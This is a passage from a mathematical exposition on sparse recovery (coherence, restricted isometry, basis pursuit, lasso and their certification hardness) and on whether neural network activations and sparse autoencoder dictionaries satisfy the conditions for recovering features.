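*Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) writes the condition as (2k − 1)μ < 1, so μ must be below 1/(2k − 1). For the theorem to guarantee recovery of every code with 10 active features, every overlap must be below 1/19, or about 0.053. For 100 active features, the limit is 1/199, or about 0.005. The theorem covers k = 1 whenever no two columns are parallel, because μ is then below 1.

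We can also apply the theorem after a search, without knowing in advance how sparse the answer is. If basis pursuit, a greedy method or a guess produces a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries, that code is the sparsest.

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary can violate it and still allow recovery. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) contrasts it with the null space property on this point. A 100-dimensional version of the earlier dictionary shows how large the gap can be between what the condition guarantees and what L1 minimisation can recover. Its columns are the 100 columns of the identity matrix, plus one column whose entries are all 0.1. The last column overlaps each of the others by 0.1, so μ = 0.1, and the theorem covers codes with up to five nonzero entries.

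The exact limit is easy to find here because every vector in the null space is a multiple of one vector, with 100 entries equal to 1 and a last entry of −10. The L1 norm of that vector is 110. Its k largest absolute values add up to 10 + (k − 1), which is less than half the norm, 55, when k is at most 45. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every code with up to 45 nonzero entries, nine times as many as the coherence theorem guarantees.

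The sparsest code remains unique slightly beyond that. Bruckstein and colleagues characterise uniqueness with the spark of D, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. The difference between two codes for the same activation lies in the null space of D, so it has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. The two codes must have at least that many between them, so a code with fewer than half as many is the unique sparsest one. In this dictionary the only dependent set contains all 101 columns, so the spark is 101 and uniqueness holds for codes with up to 50 nonzero entries.

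| Claim about every code with k nonzero entries | Largest k for the 101-column dictionary |
|---|---|
| The coherence theorem guarantees recovery | 5 |
| Basis pursuit recovers the code | 45 |
| The code is the unique sparsest one | 50 |

The coherence theorem is so conservative because its proof assumes that every pair of columns has the largest overlap and that all the overlaps reinforce one another. Most pairs in this dictionary don't overlap at all. The theorem is less conservative, but still noticeably so, for the spikes and sinusoids with which the theory began. Each spike overlaps each sinusoid by 1/√d, so for d = 10,000 the coherence is 0.01 and the theorem guarantees recovery of up to 50 nonzero entries. Candes and Tao report a limit of 0.914√d, or 91 entries, for the most favourable pairs of orthonormal bases.

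Zhao (2013), in *RSP-Based Analysis for Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Solutions to Underdetermined Linear Systems*, calls coherence-based analysis "very conservative". Refining this analysis helps only a little. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012) also uses the second-largest overlap, which raises the bound on k from 1.13 to 1.23 for one matrix. Since k is a whole number, both bounds cover only k = 1. Random dictionaries and typical codes allow much larger values of k, for reasons that go beyond pairwise overlaps.

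### A failure in three dimensions

Sometimes basis pursuit does fail, and it can then return a code that contains none of the true columns. Suppose that the true code has a strength of 1 on the column (1,0,0) and a strength of 1 on the column (0,1,0). The activation is y = (1,1,0), and the true code has an L1 norm of 2. The dictionary also has three other columns of unit length, up to rounding:

| Column | True code | Code from basis pursuit | Inner product with w |
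|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.786 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.786 |
| (0.636, 0.636, 0.436) | 0 | 0.524 | 1.00 |
| (0.369, 0.903, −0.218) | 0 | 0.524 | 1.00 |
| (0.903, 0.369, −0.218) | 0 | 0.524 | 1.00 |

The last three columns add up to (1.908, 1.908, 0), so giving each a strength of 1/1.908 = 0.524 rebuilds y with an L1 norm of about 1.57. The solution that uses the two correct columns has a larger L1 norm of 2, so minimising the L1 norm does not recover them.

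The true code is still the only code with two nonzero entries, so an exhaustive search over supports would find it. The third entry of y is zero, so a two-column code that uses any of the last three columns must use two of them, with their third entries cancelling. None of the three possible pairs then gives equal first and second entries.

We can use the vector w = (0.786, 0.786, 0) to confirm that no code that rebuilds y has an L1 norm below 1.57. The last column of the table gives the inner product of w with each column j. For any code x that rebuilds y, the inner product of w with y is the sum of the strengths xⱼ, each multiplied by the inner product of w with column j. None of these multipliers exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the sum is at most ‖x‖₁. The inner product of w with y is 0.786 + 0.786 = 1.572, so every such code has an L1 norm of at least 1.572, up to rounding. The three-column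 code reaches this bound.

It is also the only code that reaches the bound. A code can reach the bound only if every column it uses has an inner product of 1 or −1 with w, which rules out the first two columns. The other three are linearly independent, so only one combination of them gives y. A vector like w is called a dual vector because it solves a second linear program that accompanies the first. Candes and Tao use dual vectors to prove that basis pursuit recovers a code. Zhao shows that a code is the unique minimiser of the L1 norm if and only if the columns it uses are linearly independent and some w has an inner product of 1 with the columns of positive strength, −1 with those of negative strength, and strictly between −1 and 1 with all the others.

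Minimising the L1 norm selects the wrong columns because they point more directly at y. Each has an inner product of 0.90 with the unit vector in the direction of y, compared with 0.71 for each of the two true columns. The parts of the columns perpendicular to y have to cancel out, so columns less aligned with y need larger coefficients to reconstruct it. This increases the L1 norm but doesn't affect the L0 count. Basis pursuit could make the same kind of mistake in a network if feature directions cluster around common combinations of other features.

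This is consistent with the coherence theorem. The largest overlap is 0.903, between (1, 0, 0) and (0.903, 0.369, −0.218) and also between (0, 1, 0) and (0.369, 0.903, −0.218). The theorem therefore requires k < (1 + 1/0.903)/2 = 1.05, so it covers only codes with one nonzero entry. The null space property also fails for k = 2. The difference between the two codes is (−1, −1, 0.524, 0.524, 0.524), whose first two entries have an L1 norm of 2, while the other three have an L1 norm of only 1.57.

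No dictionary with more than three columns in three dimensions can have the null space property of order 2. Any four columns are linearly dependent, so some null vector has at most four nonzero entries, and its two largest in absolute value make up at least half of its L1 norm. Basis pursuit therefore fails for some codes with two nonzero entries, but it can still recover others. If the true strengths are 1 and −1, then y = (1, −1, 0), and the dual vector w = (1, −1, 0) has inner products of 1 and −1 with the first two columns. Its inner products with the other three are 0, −0.534 and 0.534, all strictly between −1 and 1, so basis pursuit recovers this code with the same dictionary and support as before.

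Zhao's test depends only on the signs of the strengths, not their sizes. For two positive strengths, w would have to start with (1, 1). Its third entry would then have to be below −0.62 to keep the inner product with the third column under 1, and above 1.24 to keep the inner products with the last two columns under 1. No number satisfies both, so basis pursuit fails for every positive mixture of the first two columns, even one with strengths of 1 and 0.01. Requiring the code to be nonnegative wouldn't help with y = (1,1,0), since the wrong code already has no negative entries. This is unfortunate for interpretability, where nonnegative strengths are the natural assumption.

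## How strong are the guarantees, and can they be checked?

The coherence theorem depends only on pairs of columns, and stronger guarantees need a condition on larger groups of columns. The best-known such condition is restricted isometry. Random dictionaries satisfy it with high probability, but checking it for a given dictionary is NP-hard.

### Restricted isometry

Candes and Tao define the restricted isometry constant δ_k of a dictionary D as the smallest number for which

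(1 − δ_k)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖x‖²

holds for every code x with at most k nonzero entries. Orthonormal columns preserve the length of every code exactly. A dictionary with more columns than rows can't do that, because it maps some nonzero codes to zero, but it can nearly preserve the length of all the sparse ones. When the columns have length 1, δ₁ is zero and δ₂ equals the coherence μ. Higher orders describe how well larger groups of columns behave.

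If δ_2k is below 1, the spark of D is above 2k, so a code with at most k nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one. Basis pursuit needs a slightly stronger condition to find it.

**Theorem.** If δ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, basis pursuit recovers every code with at most k nonzero entries.

This constant comes from *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (Cai and Zhang, 2013). Candes had proved the theorem with √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (2008). The newer constant is the best possible, because for any larger one, Cai and Zhang construct a matrix that meets the relaxed condition and a sparse code that basis pursuit fails to recover.

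The theorem has a short proof if we settle for a constant of 1/3. Write δ for δ_2k and take any nonzero vector n with Dn = 0. Sort its entries by absolute value and cut them into blocks of k, so that n₀ holds the k largest, n₁ the next k, and so on. Since Dn = 0, Dn₀ equals −(Dn₁ + Dn₂ + …). Now take the inner product of both sides with Dn₀. The left side becomes ‖Dn₀‖², which is at least (1 − δ)‖n₀‖². Candes and Tao show that the inner product of Dn₀ and Dnⱼ is at most δ‖n₀‖‖nⱼ‖ in absolute value, because the two blocks share no positions. Dividing by ‖n₀‖ gives

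(1 − δ)‖n₀‖ ≤ δ(‖n₁‖ + ‖n₂‖ + …).

No entry in a block exceeds the average absolute value in the block before it, so ‖nⱼ‖ is at most the L1 norm of the previous block divided by √k. The sum in brackets is therefore at most ‖n‖₁/√k. Since ‖n₀‖₁ is at most √k‖n₀‖, we get

‖n₀‖₁ ≤ ‖n‖₁ · δ/(1 − δ).

If δ < 1/3, the right side is less than half of ‖n‖₁, so the null space property holds. Cai and Zhang raise the limit on δ to 0.707 by writing the smaller entries as a weighted average of sparse vectors instead of cutting them into blocks.

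In the earlier 101-column dictionary, the worst group of 2k columns contains the last column and 2k − 1 of the others, which gives δ_2k = 0.1·√(2k − 1). The table compares what each condition guarantees.

| Condition | Largest k for the 101-column dictionary |
|---|---|
| Coherence theorem | 5 |
| δ_2k < 1/3 (the proof above) | 6 |
| δ_2k < 0.414 (Candes) | 9 |
| δ_2k < 0.707 (Cai and Zhang) | 25 |
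| Exact limit for basis pursuit | 45 |

Even the best constant falls well short of the exact limit, because restricted isometry is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. A single pair of columns with an overlap of 0.8 also makes δ_2k at least 0.8 for every k, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for any code, even one that uses neither column.

### Why random dictionaries work

Suppose the entries of D are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d. For a fixed code x of length 1, ‖Dx‖² is an average of d independent terms with mean 1. The probability that it differs from 1 by more than δ shrinks exponentially with d.

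Restricted isometry requires this for all sparse codes at once. There are at most (em/k)^k supports of size k, where e ≈ 2.718. Each support allows infinitely many codes, but it is enough to check a finite grid of them, whose size is some constant to the power k. The logarithm of the total number of checks is therefore about k log(m/k) plus a multiple of k. If d is a large enough multiple of k log(m/k), the chance of failure per check is so small that all the checks probably succeed together. Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, use an argument of this kind. Cai and Zhang quote the resulting bound, in which the probability that δ_k reaches a chosen value δ is at most

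2 · (12em/(kδ))^k · exp(−d(δ²/16 − δ³/48)).

To apply the theorem, we need this bound at order 2k with δ = 0.707. Cai and Zhang calculate that about 83.7·k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough when k and m/k are large, where log is the natural logarithm. They say a better probability bound might reduce the constant.

For a random dictionary, the coherence theorem needs d to be of order k² log m, because the largest overlap is roughly proportional to √(log m / d). Choosing the columns more carefully doesn't remove the square on k. The squared inner products of all pairs of columns, counting each column with itself, sum to at least m²/d, so some overlap is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d.

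With d = 10,000 and m = 100,000, the coherence of a random dictionary (its largest pairwise overlap) is about 0.064, so the coherence theorem covers up to k = 8. No dictionary of this size can have a coherence below 0.0095, so the theorem can never cover more than k = 53. The probability bound above gives restricted isometry for k = 9, with a chance of failure below one in a million. This is hardly better than coherence because the constants in the proof are so large, but the advantage increases as d and m grow together. If both are 100 times larger, coherence covers about 65 nonzero entries for a random dictionary and restricted isometry covers about 960.

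### Every code, or most codes

Basis pursuit performs much better in experiments than these guarantees suggest. For random dictionaries with twice as many columns as rows, Candes and Tao could prove recovery only when k was at most 0.023% of m. In their experiments, it succeeded for k up to about 17% of m, and they describe it as working "unreasonably well".

Part of the gap comes from loose constants, and part comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every code, including those with the worst combination of support and signs. Stojnic (2013), in *Under-determined linear systems and ℓq-optimization thresholds*, separates two limits on k for random dictionaries. Below the strong threshold, basis pursuit recovers every code. Below the weak threshold, it recovers codes with any one fixed support and set of signs, with probability close to 1 over the choice of dictionary. A typical random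 dictionary therefore works for almost all combinations of support and signs, but it may still fail on some because there are so many.

Donoho found the exact weak threshold for random dictionaries, and his work with Jared Tanner made it widely known as a phase transition. In high dimensions, the success rate drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a narrow range of k. Donoho's proof treats the codes with an L1 norm of at most 1 as a solid. Multiplying by D turns it into a new solid in d dimensions, whose corners lie among the columns and their negatives. Each support and choice of signs corresponds to a face of the original solid, and basis pursuit recovers those codes if and only if that face stays on the surface of the new one. Basis pursuit failed in the earlier three-dimensional example because the edge between the two true columns fell inside the new solid, so other columns could reach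 the same activation with a smaller L1 norm.

Stojnic describes another route, based on a theorem of Gordon. Basis pursuit fails when the null space of D contains a direction along which the L1 norm doesn't increase. For a fixed support and signs these directions form a cone, and a random null space almost certainly misses the cone if d is large enough. The number of dimensions required is approximately the minimum over τ ≥ 0 of

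k(1 + τ²) + (m − k) · E[(|g| − τ)₊²],

where g is a standard Gaussian number, E is the average, and (|g| − τ)₊ is |g| − τ when this is positive and zero otherwise. As k/m becomes small, the minimum approaches 2k log(m/k). This is the same law as before, with a constant of 2 instead of 83.7.

For m = 100,000 and k = 1,890, the minimum is just under 10,000, at about τ = 1.74. The weak threshold for d = 10,000 is therefore about 1,900 nonzero entries. If the strengths can't be negative and the program enforces this, a similar formula gives about 2,400. For dictionaries with twice as many columns as rows, the threshold is 19% of m, close to the 17% that Candes and Tao observed. Applying Gordon's theorem to all supports and signs together gives a guarantee for every code with up to about 300 nonzero entries when d = 10,000.

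| Guarantee for d = 10,000 and m = 100,000 | Codes | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, random dictionary | Every | 8 |
| Restricted isometry, random dictionary | Every | 9 |
| Coherence, smallest overlaps possible | Every | At most 53 |
| Gordon's theorem, random dictionary | Every | About 300 |
| Weak threshold, random dictionary | Most | About 1,900 |

"Most" means most supports and signs when all of them are equally likely. A network's inputs may favour particular combinations of features, and L1 relaxation could fail on those.

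### Noise and the exact support

Suppose that y = Dx + z, where the error z has length at most ε. Basis pursuit can allow for the error by minimising ‖x‖₁ over the codes with ‖y − Dx‖ ≤ ε. Cai and Zhang show that if δ_2k < 0.707 and x has at most k nonzero entries, the distance between the solution and x is at most

2ε · √(2(1 + δ_2k)) / (1 − √2·δ_2k).

For δ_2k = 0.4 the bound is 7.7ε, and for δ_2k = 0.7 it is about 370ε. If x has small nonzero entries beyond its k largest, the bound increases by a constant times their L1 norm divided by √k. The constant is 5.5 when δ_2k = 0.4. The solution is stable because a small error in the activation causes a limited error in the code, but that limit can be large. If the activation error is 10% of the length of the code and δ_2k = 0.4, the recovered code could be off by 77% of its length.

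Random noise is less harmful than worst-case noise. If z has independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, its length is about σ√d. Cai and Zhang also consider a variant that limits the inner product between the residual y − Dx and each column, instead of the residual's length. The variant's error is at most a constant times σ√(k log m). With d = 10,000, m = 100,000, k = 9 and δ_2k = 0.4, their error bounds are about 790σ for the first method and 190σ for the variant.

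A common alternative, the lasso, uses the L1 penalty introduced earlier:

minimise ½‖y − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖₁.

A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse fit. The factor of ½ only changes the scale of λ.

A code can be close to the true one and still use the wrong columns. This matters in interpretability, where the support is the list of features in the explanation. To see when the lasso finds the right support S, suppose first that there is no noise. Let D_S contain the columns in S, and let s be the vector of signs of their strengths. At a solution that uses exactly these columns with the right signs, the inner product of each column in S with the residual must equal λ times its sign. The residual is also a combination of the columns in S, so it must be λw, where

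w = D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s.

The solution is optimal only if every other column's inner product with w is at most 1 in absolute value. The irrepresentable condition requires these absolute values to be strictly below 1. It is the earlier dual-vector test with one particular w, whereas basis pursuit succeeds if any suitable w exists.

The following correlated columns violate the condition:

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).
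The true code is y = a + b, so w = (1, 1, 0), and the inner product of c with w is 4/3.

The three columns are linearly independent, so y has only one code and basis pursuit returns it. But for λ below 1/3, the lasso assigns a strength of 1 − 3λ to both a and b, and 3λ to c. With λ = 0.1, the strengths are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. Reducing λ brings the code closer to the true one but never removes c. Between λ = 1/3 and λ = 4/3, the lasso uses only c.

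The irrepresentable condition can fail even when restricted isometry holds. In the 101-column dictionary, take a code with equal positive strengths on 20 of the first 100 columns. The last column has an inner product of 20 × 0.1 = 2 with w, so the lasso includes it for every small λ, even though Cai and Zhang's theorem covers all codes with up to 25 nonzero entries. The coherence condition implies the irrepresentable condition, but it covers far fewer codes. With noise, the inner products with w must stay below 1 by some margin. The penalty λ must also be large enough to keep noise from activating unused columns, and the true strengths must be large enough that the penalty does not shrink them to zero.

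Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method that chooses columns one at a time instead of optimising over all of them at once. At each step, it adds the column whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value, then refits the strengths of all the chosen columns by least squares. A step needs only one inner product per column and a small least-squares problem, so the method is fast when k is small. It has the same coherence guarantee as basis pursuit, and Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) note in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* that restricted isometry gives guarantees for it too. In the example with a, b and c, orthogonal matching pursuit chooses c first, because the inner product with y is 4/3 for c and 1 for a and b. If it stops after two steps, it returns c and one true column. A third step adds the other true column, and refitting reduces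 the strength of c to zero. For random dictionaries, order k log m dimensions are enough for the method to recover a typical code, but generally not enough for it to recover every code in k steps.

### Checking a given dictionary is NP-hard

The probability bound helps a researcher who draws a dictionary at random, but one who already has a dictionary would like to compute δ_2k for it. Checking every group of 2k columns is infeasible even for k = 9, since a dictionary with 100,000 columns has about 10⁷⁴ groups of 18.

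Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, prove that testing a matrix for restricted isometry is NP-hard. They start from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some k columns of an integer matrix are linearly dependent. They divide the matrix by a number large enough that it never lengthens a vector, so only the lower inequality matters. If k columns are dependent, the matrix maps some nonzero k-sparse vector to zero, and restricted isometry of order k fails for every δ below 1. If no k columns are dependent, the determinant of the inner products of any k of the original columns is a positive integer. Because it is at least 1, the squared length of Dx stays above some tiny fraction of ‖x‖² for every nonzero k-sparse x. Restricted isometry then holds for a particular δ just below 1, so testing for that δ settles whether k columns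 are dependent.

Tillmann and Pfetsch give a similar proof and extend it to the null space property. Let α_k be the largest share of a nonzero null vector's L1 norm that any k entries can contain. If some k columns are dependent, a null vector has all of its norm on those k positions, so α_k = 1. Otherwise, α_k is below 1. Computing α_k therefore determines whether any k columns are dependent, so it is NP-hard as well.

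Tillmann and Pfetsch point out that these proofs leave a gap. The proofs show that it is hard to tell whether the constants are below 1 or extremely close to it, but recovery requires δ_2k < 0.707 or α_k < ½. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) closes the gap for restricted isometry. It shows that for every δ between 0 and 1, there are constants λ₁ and λ₂ above 1 for which it is NP-hard to distinguish matrices that satisfy restricted isometry of order k with constant δ from matrices that fail it even at the smaller order k/λ₁ with the looser constant λ₂δ. Approximating δ_k to within a small enough factor is therefore NP-hard too, but the result doesn't rule out a test that is wrong by a larger factor.

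All three results concern the worst case, and Bandeira and colleagues stress that some matrices are easy to check. Random dictionaries may still be hard to check. Weed reports that *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) proves this for a natural random model, assuming that a certain problem about finding dense parts of random graphs is hard. So we can know that almost all random dictionaries satisfy restricted isometry and still be unable to confirm that the one we drew does.

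### What a researcher can still verify

Restricted isometry is often easy to disprove. If any two columns have an overlap above 0.707, the theorem does not apply, although basis pursuit may still work. To show that recovery succeeds, a researcher can compute the coherence, but Tillmann and Pfetsch note that it often guarantees recovery only at sparsity levels too small to be useful.

Linear programming can give a stronger guarantee than coherence. For each position i, a linear program maximises nᵢ over the vectors n with Dn = 0 and an L1 norm of at most 1. The largest of these m results is α₁, the greatest share of the L1 norm that a single entry can make up. Any k entries then make up at most kα₁, so basis pursuit recovers every code with k < 1/(2α₁) nonzero entries. This limit is never below the one from coherence, because the coherence proof uses only an upper bound on α₁. For the 101-column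 dictionary, α₁ is 1/11 and both limits guarantee recovery up to k = 5. With 100,000 columns, the method requires solving 100,000 large linear programs.

Zhao's dual-vector test gives an exact answer for a single code. A vector w that passes the test is called a dual certificate for that code. We can find w by solving one linear program and check it by computing one inner product per column.

A code can have a certificate without being the sparsest. In the earlier three-dimensional failure, the wrong code, with three columns, had a certificate, while the true code, with two, had none. Certificates are most useful when the true code is known, as in a test with artificial activations. A researcher can draw supports and signs at random and record how often a certificate exists. If 1,000 independent draws all succeed, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This test estimates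 how often basis pursuit works without computing δ_2k or α_k, but the estimate applies only to codes drawn in the same way as the test codes.

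## Do network activations meet the conditions for recovery?

The guarantees for L1 minimisation assume that an activation is a linear sum of features, that few features are active, that their directions overlap little, and that the remainder is small noise. Most of these assumptions are together called the linear representation hypothesis. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) states it as y = Dx with three conditions: D has far more columns than rows, no two columns overlap by more than a small ε, and x has at most k nonzero entries, with k much smaller than m. Some of these assumptions have better evidence than others.

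### Linear sums

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that y = Dx. Linear accessibility means that each feature's strength can be recovered, at least approximately, by taking the inner product of y with a fixed vector for that feature. Steering experiments, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a direction, give evidence about representation. Evidence about accessibility comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property such as sentiment from an activation. Both methods have worked for many properties, but a successful probe for one property doesn't show that the rest of the activation is a sum of such properties.

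*From Flat to Hierarchical* cites counterexamples from two groups. Csordás and colleagues found "onion-like" representations that no linear map could read in a network trained on a copying task. Engels and colleagues found that some concepts, such as the days of the week, occupy several dimensions rather than one direction. Vompa (2026) replies in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that even if the days form a curved set, each day is a single point on it, which a linear readout can pick out.

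This reply keeps the equation y = Dx but makes recovery harder. Suppose the seven days are unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, so that neighbouring days overlap by 0.62. An activation that contains only Tuesday correctly has a code with one nonzero entry. But Monday plus Wednesday equals 1.25 times Tuesday, so a text about Monday and Wednesday gives the same activation as a text that is strongly about Tuesday. The Tuesday code has both the lower L0 count (1 against 2) and the lower L1 norm (1.25 against 2), so the relaxation finds the sparsest code, which is wrong for the text about Monday and Wednesday.

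### Few active features

The usual argument for sparsity is that any piece of text expresses only a small fraction of all possible concepts. This is plausible but hard to test, because the number of active features depends on the dictionary, and the researcher usually chooses that number or penalises it during training. Vompa, for example, allowed 32 active features per activation in one layer of CLIP, an image model, and in one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. A standard sparse autoencoder left 30% of the variance unexplained in CLIP and 0.1% in Qwen3-4B. The 0.1% figure shows that a good sparse approximation exists, at least as measured by variance, but not that Qwen3-4B represents about 32 things at a time.

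In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many features a layer represents across a whole dataset. They train a sparse autoencoder, compute each feature's share of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. If 1,000 features have equal shares, the result is 1,000, and if a few features dominate, it is much lower. In toy models with known features, the estimate correlated at 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. By this estimate, networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more features than neurons, which Bereska and colleagues suggest is because the inputs to these tasks are not sparse. L1 minimisation may be unnecessary for these networks, since their features could have orthogonal directions. However, the estimate doesn't give k for any single input.

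Even if k is small, the active features are not a random selection. A text about a poodle is also about a dog and an animal, so limits for typical supports, such as the weak threshold, may be too optimistic.

### Overlapping directions

Coherence records only the largest overlap between two columns. Both *From Flat to Hierarchical* and its companion paper by Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, also measure the Babel function, which adds overlaps up:

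μ₁(r) = the largest total overlap, in absolute value, between one column and r others.

A column that overlaps ten others by 0.05 each makes μ₁(10) at least 0.5, even if no overlap in the dictionary exceeds 0.05. Basis pursuit recovers every code with k nonzero entries if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. This condition is never stricter than the one in the coherence theorem, because μ₁(r) is at most rμ.

The two papers compare standard sparse autoencoders, which predict a code in one pass, with MP-SAE, a variant that adds one column at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. Both were trained on images of handwritten digits and on activations from four vision models, with 25 columns per dimension for the vision models. The MP-SAE dictionaries had larger Babel values than the standard ones, so their columns overlapped more overall. But the columns that MP-SAE used together on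 the same input overlapped less, while standard sparse autoencoders often activated interfering columns together.

These comparisons rank the dictionaries but don't establish that any of them meets a recovery condition. Different training methods also gave dictionaries with different coherence for the same activations, so the coherence of a learned dictionary is weak evidence about the network. Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders favour nearly orthogonal dictionaries because one-pass recovery works only when overlaps are small. Low coherence in a standard sparse autoencoder may therefore result more from the encoder than from the features.

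The coherence theorem would be of limited use here even with the least coherent dictionary possible. For a layer with 768 dimensions and a dictionary with 25 times as many columns, the smallest possible coherence is 0.035, so the theorem can guarantee recovery for at most 14 active features.

One reason to expect large overlaps in trained networks is that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, a finding by Prieto and colleagues that Vompa cites. Each feature then strengthens the reading of the other. This is useful for most texts, but in a text about Christmas in July it makes "December" look present when it isn't.

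Park and colleagues found that in a hierarchy, a parent concept and its children tend to have orthogonal directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* builds on this finding by testing sparse autoencoders on an artificial tree of 11 parent concepts, three of which have three children each. Even when the overlaps were small, two standard sparse autoencoders aligned the children's dictionary columns with their parents'. A third, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels separate but introduced negative overlaps between siblings. MP-SAE recovered the structure both between and within levels until the overlaps became large. The failures at small overlaps probably come from learning the dictionary rather than from the features' geometry, since a few nearly orthogonal directions are easy to decode once they are known.

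High coherence can also be harmless. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions each consist of a distinct part plus a large multiple of one shared vector. The distinct parts are nearly orthogonal. If the shared part is three times as long as the distinct part, every pair of directions overlaps by about 0.9, and the coherence theorem guarantees recovery only for k = 1. But removing the shared component from each activation leaves the distinct parts, for which L1 minimisation could work well. Garg and colleagues show that taking the activation's inner product with a fixed vector for each feature can also recover the feature's strength, if that vector differs from the one that represents the feature.

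### What the features leave out

The noise bounds for L1 minimisation depend on the size of the residual, and the residual is often large. Vompa's results include two encoders that refine their codes in several steps:

| Encoder | Variance unexplained, CLIP | Variance unexplained, Qwen3-4B | Increase in Qwen3-4B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30.0% | 0.11% | 0.100 |
| 16 refinement steps | 24.2% | 0.12% | 0.132 |
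| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 23.8% | 0.10% | 0.041 |

The last column gives the increase in the model's prediction error, from a baseline of 1.98, when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

An unexplained variance of 30% means an error of about 55% of the activation's typical length, measured from the mean. With δ_2k = 0.4, Cai and Zhang's bound on the error in the recovered code is 7.7 times as large, or more than four times the activation's typical length, which is too loose to be useful. For Qwen3-4B, the activation error is about 3% of the typical length and the bound is about 26%, which is at least informative.

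But 0.1% of the variance can matter. Vompa finds that some activations in language models are extreme outliers, and fitting these explains much of the variance but leaves weaker features poorly reconstructed. The residuals in Qwen3-4B are also unlikely to be random noise. The three encoders left nearly the same amount of variance unexplained, but one increased the loss three times as much as another, so the direction of the error must matter as well as its size.

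Structured error harms feature recovery more than random error does. If the residual points in a random direction, its inner product with any given column is typically its length divided by √d, or 1% of its length when d = 10,000. If it points along a column, its whole length appears as a false reading of that feature. Vompa's noise guarantee requires the noise to be independent of both the dictionary and the code.

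*From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders fail to explain, which Engels and colleagues call "dark matter", may include features that no single linear map can read. In all four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than standard sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features. The paper acknowledges that this is indirect evidence, because a better reconstruction doesn't identify what the other encoders missed.

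### Storing features and using them

A network has to compute with its features, but a layer can't run a linear program to recover them first. Each neuron in the next layer takes an inner product with the activation, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, as an upper limit on superposition in their toy models. If no algorithm could recover the features from the d numbers in an activation, one layer couldn't either.

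Shi and colleagues give an example in which two sparse features share one dimension. No linear decoder explains more than half of either feature's variance, but a decoder that sets negative values to zero explains nearly all of it as the features become rarer. We can see why when the features are nonnegative and point in opposite directions, so that the shared dimension holds y = x₁ − x₂. A positive y then gives x₁ and a negative y gives x₂, unless both features are present at once.

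Garg and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that linear decoding estimate every strength to within ε for every code with at most k nonzero entries between −1 and 1. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k active features together change any reading by at most ε. A random dictionary has overlaps this small when the number of dimensions d is of order (k²/ε²) log m, so that many dimensions are sufficient.

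They also prove that on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary, even if the decoder can use any reading vectors. The proof uses the matrix of inner products between the m reading vectors and the m feature directions. Each diagonal entry must be close to 1. The matrix has rank at most d, but a theorem of Alon implies that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and very small entries elsewhere has high rank. If d is too small, any large enough group of features must therefore contain an interfering pair. A counting argument then shows that some reading vector interferes with at least 2k features, by more than ε/k each. At least k of these interferences have the same sign, so an input with k of the corresponding features produces an error above ε.

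Adding a constant and an increasing activation function barely changes this limit for features that are either on or off. The limit is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension. The decoder in that example succeeds on average because the features seldom occur together, whereas Garg and colleagues require a decoder to succeed on every k-sparse input.

### The bound for a typical input

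Vompa relaxes the requirement that decoding must work for every sparse code. Fix a support with k features and draw the columns of D independently and uniformly from all unit vectors. The strengths can have any distribution with absolute values of at most 1, but they must be independent of the directions. Without noise, the inner product of y with column i equals xᵢ plus the interference

I = the sum of xⱼ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ over the other active features j.

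Each overlap U = ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ is symmetric around zero and has variance 1/d. Vompa shows that the average of exp(tU) is at most exp(t²/(2d)) for every t, as it would be for a Gaussian with the same variance. Because the overlaps with column i are independent, these averages multiply, and the average of exp(tI) is at most exp(t²k/(2d)). Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Applying it to exp(tI), and doubling the result to include negative interference, gives

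P(|I| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−tε + t²k/(2d)).

The right side is smallest at t = dε/k, where it equals 2 · exp(−dε²/(2k)). There are m features to decode, so the probability that any of them has too much interference is at most m times this. To keep it below a chosen failure probability η, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/η).

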